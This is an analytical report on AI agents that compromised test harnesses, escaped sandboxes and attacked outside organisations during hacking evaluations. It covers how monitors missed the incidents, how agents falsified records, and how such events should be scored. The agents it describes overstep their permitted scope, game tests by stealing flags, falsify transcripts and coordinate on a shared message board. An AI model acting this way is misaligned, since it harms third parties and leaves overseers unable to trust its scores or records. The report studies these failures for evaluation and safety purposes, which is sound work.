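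Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes situations. That concern is reasonable for models with high cheating rates. A low rate is much weaker evidence that a model will behave well when more is at stake, because a model that behaves well on office tasks may still cheat on a hacking task it cannot solve.

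### Searching millions of transcripts

Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it usually only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample can give a good estimate of common behaviour but easily misses rare events. Anthropic's first full search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, spread across six runs. A random sample of one run in ten would have had about a 53% chance of missing all six.

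Anthropic relied on AI agents for the full search because there were so many transcripts, and the agents overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. One of these runs contained the fourth incident, so a careful reading of the original 141,006 would not have found it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

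Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on the method, but four cases are too few to show how often it would miss one. The first scan was also designed to detect internet access, so it could easily have missed a run in which a model stole a flag or altered a score without going online. The search is therefore much better evidence about harm to outsiders than about the validity of Anthropic's scores.

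### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They included an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the actions have occurred, and Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, which can block an action before it happens.

| Model in the incident | Offline monitor | Auto-mode classifier |
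|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% of actions |
| Internal research model | Would have flagged the incident | Would have blocked 7% of actions |

The offline monitor failed on the incident that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the model's actions as permitted. When Anthropic gave the monitor the prompts, actions and results without the reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

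Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and the monitor did not need one. The model's reasoning was still a poor guide to the evidence it received. It clearly identified incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions, while separate copies that saw each result on its own judged 79% of the results to come from real systems.

Ignoring the reasoning would have exposed one attack, but it does not work in every case. The monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if the model's reasoning had not described the harm, because the actions and results alone did not make it clear.

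Hacking tests are especially hard to monitor because a forbidden attack can look like a permitted one. Anthropic thinks the auto-mode classifier blocked so little of the research model's run because the run resembled an ordinary CTF task, which the classifier had instructions to allow. Anthropic's classifiers for blocking cyber misuse flagged more than 40% of the turns in every incident, but they also flag legitimate hacking, so evaluators cannot use them to tell forbidden attacks from permitted ones.

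For this reason, Anthropic now tells outside evaluators to give their monitor the scope of the exercise and have it watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity together. Anthropic has also built monitors that block attempts to escape a sandbox. In its tests, they reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But Anthropic designed the monitors after the incidents, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of attack.

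### OpenAI's estimate of what monitoring would have caught

Before July 2026, OpenAI ran reasoning monitors on many of its large training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on the ExploitGym evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

An agent first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of July 11. If OpenAI is counting from then, the alert would have come by the afternoon of July 10, almost nine days before the one that staff acted on. Staff would have had time to prevent the breach, but perhaps not to stop the agents from reaching the internet, which they did on July 8.

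The estimate is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and more than a thousand of them were using the message board. But it benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's offline monitor, which wasn't built for the Irregular incidents, is probably a better guide to how a monitor performs on a new problem, and it would have missed one incident in three.

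Staff also have to act on alerts, and in June OpenAI's staff let a run continue after one. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. According to its technical report, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system identifies concerning activity. It is also adding safeguards that do not depend on what a model writes: sensors on its machines and decoys that should reveal an intruder.

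### Falsified and missing records

All of these methods depend on accurate records. In OpenAI's incident, agents falsified entries in some transcripts as small trials, which Wijk and colleagues found easy to spot. The investigators also looked for subtler falsification and found none. Many agents wanted to edit or delete their records afterwards, but the investigators saw none succeed.

They acknowledge that a sufficiently successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. They doubt that this happened mainly because they would expect to see some intermediate cases between crude attempts and perfect concealment. This is a good argument if agents improve gradually, but a weaker one if one agent found a method that worked completely and others copied it.

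These findings are compatible with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. The statement does not cover attempts that OpenAI did not notice.

Records can also be incomplete without deception. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset, and some appeared to end early. The AI agents that helped with the investigation also made errors. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

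### What a clean review can establish

When a review finds no cheating or compromise, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the review was to find them if they had occurred. Suppose that 5% of runs are compromised. If a review catches 80% of those and raises no false alarms, only about 1% of the runs it clears are compromised. If it catches 20%, about 4% are, which is only slightly below the rate before the review.

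The audit method can greatly affect how much cheating is found. Kouremetis and colleagues audited each of their 1,518 runs individually and found signs of cheating in more than a third of the passes under ordinary instructions. An earlier audit they cite, the Meerkat study, found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. Differences in models and conditions probably explain some of the gap, but it is large enough that a low rate is not reassuring unless the reviewers' method is known.

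Kouremetis and colleagues found that stricter instructions shifted cheating from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. A reviewer who checked only for web searches would have overestimated how much the instructions helped.

Reviewers checking whether a score is inflated can concentrate on the runs that passed, because a failed attempt to cheat does not add a false success. They also need to review the failed runs if they want to find harm. The attacks on real organisations in Irregular's tests could not have captured a flag, so a review limited to passes could have missed them all.

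A clean review can therefore support only a limited claim, for example that reviewers read every passing run and found no sign of certain kinds of cheating. If they also know how often their method misses those kinds, they can estimate how much might remain. That estimate doesn't cover kinds of cheating the method has never had to detect. AISI warns that its own methods may become less effective as models improve, so a clean result may deserve less confidence for a stronger model than for a weaker one.

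Separate records that agree provide better evidence. The credentials OpenAI found among its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and an outside account the agents had used, according to the OpenAI technical report. The agents would have had to alter records at both companies to hide the connection.

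## Whether a harness compromise counts as a capability result

Suppose a review finds that a model took its flag from the grader and never exploited the target. The model failed the task, but it also broke into a system that its testers had tried to protect. Whether that counts as a result depends on which question the evaluator is asking:

- Did the model solve this task as intended?
- What is the model able to do?
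- What does the model tend to do when it has the chance?

People who disagree about these cases are often answering different questions. A compromised run can be scored as a failure and still be good evidence of skill, or it can reveal a worrying tendency while showing hardly any skill.

### Three ways to score the same runs

Take a test of 100 tasks. A model solves 60 as intended, passes 15 by compromising the harness, and fails the other 25. The evaluator can treat the 15 in three ways:

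| Treatment of the 15 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Count them as successes | 75 / 100 | 75% |
| Discard them | 60 / 85 | 70.6% |

The model solved 60% of the tasks as intended, but this figure may understate its skill, because it might have solved some of the 15 without the shortcut. If it would have solved a fraction r of them, its score with a sound harness would have been 60 + 15r percent, between 60% and 75%.

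Discarding the 15 tasks gives the right score only if r is about 71%, the model's success rate on the other 85. Models often cheat because they are stuck, not at random, so r may be lower. On the message board in the July incident, for example, agents mostly discussed tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. If the 15 tasks are that hard, r might be only 10%, and the score with a sound harness would be 61.5%. Discarding them would then overstate the score by nine points, because it removes the hardest tasks from the test, while counting them as failures would understate it by only 1.5 points.

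Discarding also makes comparisons between models unfair. If another model solves the same 60 tasks and fails the other 40 without cheating, it scores 60%, while the model that cheated scores 70.6%.

Counting shortcuts as failures instead understates the score when a model could have solved the tasks without them. If r is 90%, the score with a sound harness would be 73.5%, and counting the 15 as failures understates it by 13.5 points. Evaluators can estimate r by rerunning the tasks without the shortcut. In Anthropic's BrowseComp reruns, r was about 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rerun can slightly overestimate r, since a model that tried honestly before it cheated gets another honest attempt.

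### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of treatment mattered far more when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

METR measures capability by a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success, P, falls as the tasks get longer:

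P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b controls how steeply success falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, P is 50%. METR calculated h for each treatment of the cheating attempts:

| Treatment | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not published |
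| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. In the 100-task example, the same choice changed the score only from 60% to 75%.

A time horizon can be this sensitive because it depends heavily on the longest tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.7. A model that completes 49% of 12-hour tasks then has a time horizon of about 11 hours. If counting its cheating attempts as successes raises that share to 90%, the horizon rises to about 277 hours, even though no task in the test is nearly that long.

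METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 270-hour estimate is well beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

The 11.3-hour estimate has the narrowest published interval, but it assumes that the model could not have solved any of the tasks it cheated on honestly. It would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, as Transformer points out. METR thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the instructions could change this estimate considerably even if the model's skill stayed the same.

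METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It also believed that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. An invalid score need not prevent a decision about a threshold if there is other evidence. Some of the evidence here came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.

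### Evidence of skill or a broken measurement

A harness compromise arguably counts as a capability result because the model beat a defended system. A benchmark target is often a program with a known flaw, and some of its defences may be turned off, whereas the people who run a sandbox are trying to keep the model inside it. Breaking out may therefore be better evidence of a model's ability to attack real organisations than capturing another flag.

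OpenAI's breach is the best example of a harness compromise that shows capability. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counts at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities that the models used across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Recording those runs only as failed ExploitGym tasks would omit the most impressive hacking in them.

The argument against counting a harness compromise as a capability result is that a score is meant to measure a particular skill. An ExploitGym score is supposed to show how often a model can turn a given flaw into a working attack, and a model that steals the flag has not shown that it can do this. Hamin and Edelman warn that such successes make a score less useful for decisions about real-world use, because the score can rise without any improvement in the skill being tested.

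OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to run its own code. This was a real exploit of the test program, but it is weak evidence that Astra could have exploited the assigned flaw. OpenAI warns that familiarity with old flaws may have inflated Astra's score of 100%.

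The argument against counting harness compromises is correct about the score. If the 15 compromises in the example above count as successes, the resulting 75% could mean that the model solved 75 tasks or that it solved 60 and compromised the harness on 15 others. But this is no reason to ignore the compromises when judging what the model can do. It is harder to determine how much skill they show.

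### How much skill a compromise shows

A compromise may be the work of many agents. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents on the message board reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The breach is therefore poor evidence of what one agent can do in one run.

The July breach is much better evidence of what a model can do for an attacker who can afford to run many copies of it. OpenAI's own capability tests are not limited to a single agent, and its experts let Astra use up to 64 subagents when they tested it against real software. The evaluator should report how many agents took part and how much computing they used. Some steps of the breach can also be credited to individual agents, such as the two that separately took control of the virtual machine around their containers.

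Practice also complicates the question, because IM1, the research model behind most of the agents, may owe some of its success against OpenAI's package service to familiarity. Agents were misusing that service during IM1's training. Familiarity is a much weaker explanation for the break-in at Hugging Face, because those systems were largely new to IM1.

The strength of the defences matters at least as much. OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws to get out, while the models in Anthropic's incidents were already online and used basic techniques. Anthropic reports that the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access to an outside system. A less capable model could probably have done the same.

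That run is more informative about the model's tendencies, but even that evidence is mixed. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented this. It tried seven more times later in the run, and in between it attacked systems that belonged to someone else. Using basic techniques does not show that a model lacks advanced ones, because it doesn't need a sophisticated attack when a simple one works.

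Evaluators can easily misjudge how strong a defence was. Astra took 29 hours to build its first working attack on a browser, and OpenAI's experts then found that the version they had given it lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Without that check, OpenAI would have reported success against a weaker target than it had intended. A compromised harness seldom gets such a check, because its operators want to repair it quickly.

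It is also hard to repeat a compromise under controlled conditions. One genuine success shows that a model can do something, but not how often. If one run in 10,000 breaks out, most individual users face little risk, but a laboratory running tens of thousands of agents should expect it to happen. Agents had also got through the package service by other routes in May and June, so OpenAI's breach was not a single lucky event. But OpenAI has not published how many agents tried and failed, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate.

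Finally, there is usually no human baseline. METR's time horizon has a clear meaning because METR knows roughly how long its tasks take people, but nobody has measured how long a team of professional hackers would need to get into Hugging Face's systems from the same starting point. Even OpenAI's planned cyber tests have this weakness. OpenAI set the threshold for one of its biology tests at about 31%, close to the 80th percentile of 36 human experts, but it describes no comparable human results for Astra's attacks on the browser and the operating system.

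Because of these problems, a compromise measures capability imprecisely, but it still provides some evidence. OpenAI's breach is strong evidence that a large group of agents can find and combine unknown flaws without human direction, while Anthropic's incidents are weak evidence of unusual skill.

### Separate results for score, capability and propensity

An evaluator can avoid much of the dispute by reporting a task score, a capability result and a propensity result. In the example of 100 tasks, the score would be 60%, with a note that the model passed another 15 by compromising the harness. The capability result would describe what the model defeated, how well defended that target was, and how many agents and how much compute the attack took. The propensity result would be how often the model attempted a compromise.

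The propensity figure needs a clear denominator. If every attempt to compromise the harness succeeded, the model tried in 15% of all runs, but in 37.5% of the 40 runs in which it did not solve the task as intended. The higher figure is a better guide to how the model behaves when it is stuck.

OpenAI's tests of Astra come close to this arrangement. For the ExploitGym score, OpenAI now requires both a flag and confirmation from an AI judge that the model exploited the intended flaw, whereas in July it checked only the flag. It also uses a newer version of the benchmark, which has 869 tasks instead of 898 and keeps the environment offline throughout the run.

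To measure the ability to break out, OpenAI built a separate test called Sandbox Bench. Like SandboxEscapeBench, it makes escape the assigned task, so a model that breaks through has done what its testers asked. Its 22 challenges use software of the kinds found in OpenAI's own systems, and all but one involve a previously unknown flaw:

| Type of software | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
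| Runtimes, which execute programs | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Parsers, which read files | 0 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Proxies, which control outgoing connections | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

The difference in the totals is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the sample is too small to compare the categories. A direct test like this solves several of the problems with judging a breach, because the evaluator knows which model attacked which software and can repeat the attempt.

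Sandbox Bench does not measure how often either model would try to escape without being told to. To measure this, OpenAI added a "honeypot" to some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks by hiding a second flag in a nearby part of the harness. Reaching it took about as much skill as solving one of the easier tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task honestly 1.3% of the time.

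Astra, the model that was much better at breaking out, was therefore the one that did not try. When OpenAI instructed it to attack the honeypot in another experiment, it sometimes reached the hidden flag. A single number could not show both facts.

Reporting harness compromises separately from task results has drawbacks, though a single score would hide the compromises more thoroughly. Readers and journalists tend to want one number, and a developer could put an embarrassing compromise where few people will look. Evaluators also have to find compromises before they can report them.

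### What OpenAI's follow-up tests found

OpenAI also examined how its models dealt with other agents. It looked at their reasoning during the honeypot tasks, and in another test it gave them a simulated message board containing improper instructions, such as to disclose private information:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Speculated about other agents and contacting them | 43% | Under 4% |
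| Interacted with the message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the board's improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

These are large improvements. Poor detection is unlikely to explain the honeypot result, because when OpenAI told Astra to attack the honeypot, a monitor that could see Astra's reasoning and actions caught every successful attack.

The results may still depend on whether Astra suspected it was being tested. OpenAI found that Astra often reasoned about whether the honeypot tasks were deliberately impossible. OpenAI also warns that the test covers only two planted services, so a rate of zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

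A test by AISI shows why that warning matters. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects or took similar out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in two of 500, or 0.4%. The same model's rate was therefore 0%, 0.4% or 12%, depending on the test and its wording.

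AISI also found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it rightly believes nobody real is involved, these rates overstate the danger. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results. The incident involving Claude Mythos 5 is a reason for caution, because that model also wrote that its surroundings were simulated, but it was wrong.

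### What Anthropic's follow-up tests found

Anthropic recreated parts of the summer's incidents in simulation and used an AI auditor to pressure its models. In a capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted severely harmful actions, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Another scenario gave models ordinary programming work that they could not finish without probing or crossing their sandbox's boundary.

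| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking scenario | Attempted sandbox escape in the programming scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Anthropic's own results show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. The models also rank differently in the two scenarios. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape during programming work, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs. Evaluators should therefore treat a propensity rate as specific to the kind of situation in which it was measured.

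The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every hacking run with severe harm, the model also appeared to believe, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model accepted that the infrastructure was real but reasoned that the people were bots or actors. This justification is more troubling because it could lead to harm wherever a model misjudges whom it is dealing with.

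Another scenario imitated the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic made the exploits simple so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs, which supports the view that training can greatly change a model's propensity to attack. But because the scenario was simplified, the production models' results are limited evidence of how Claude models would have behaved in OpenAI's place.

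Lower rates in newer models are encouraging only if evaluators still detect the behaviour when it occurs. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, but said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Compromises and safety thresholds

*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One is to find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Neither condition requires the evidence to come from a planned test,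 so an accidental breach could in principle count.

Some outside critics thought a harness compromise should count as a capability result. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), counsel at the advocacy group Encode AI said that the model behind the breach appeared to meet the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, agreed, pointing out that the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws.

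The breach does not clearly satisfy the condition about exploits, because it involved a small number of systems rather than "many". It comes closer to meeting the condition about complete attacks, because no person directed the agents or even gave them the goal of attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI later wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which makes it difficult to argue that the targets were too weak to count. The best objection is that the framework concerns what "the model" can do, while this attack depended on hundreds of agents and some leaked passwords.

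OpenAI did not publicly change a rating because of the breach. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in a system card from July 9, when the agents were already online but the company did not yet know. In its July 21 disclosure, OpenAI said it would take the completed review to its Safety Advisory Group under the framework. On August 7, it still described GPT-5.6 Sol as High and did not say what the group had concluded.

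Keeping Sol at High is defensible, since it accounted for only about 5% of the agents and later solved just one of the 22 Sandbox Bench challenges. The case for a Critical rating is stronger for IM1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls Astra the first model the company had designated Critical, so IM1 evidently had not received that rating. OpenAI never meant to release IM1, but the rating would still have mattered, because the framework also requires safeguards for Critical models during development.

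OpenAI based Astra's rating on benchmarks and expert tests, and said that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. On Irregular's FrontierCyber test, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI evidently did not require Astra to beat every strong defence before giving it the higher rating. It would be inconsistent to accept that evidence for Astra and treat a real break-in as irrelevant to IM1, even though planned tests show more clearly what one model did.

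For Astra, the breach affected the safeguards much more than the capability rating. OpenAI now plans for harm from the model's own unauthorised actions as well as from malicious users, and a new model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it internally. Anthropic has made its simulated incidents a standard part of testing before release.

This is a sensible use of evidence about propensity, but it can leave a gap in the capability assessment. Epoch AI argued the day after OpenAI's disclosure that benchmarks and expert opinion had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. If so, the breach mainly revealed the models' propensities, and their capability ratings needed little change. But that argument works only for models that evaluators have already tested well. When a compromise reveals a skill that the planned tests missed, a developer that responds only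 by improving safeguards may leave the capability rating too low.
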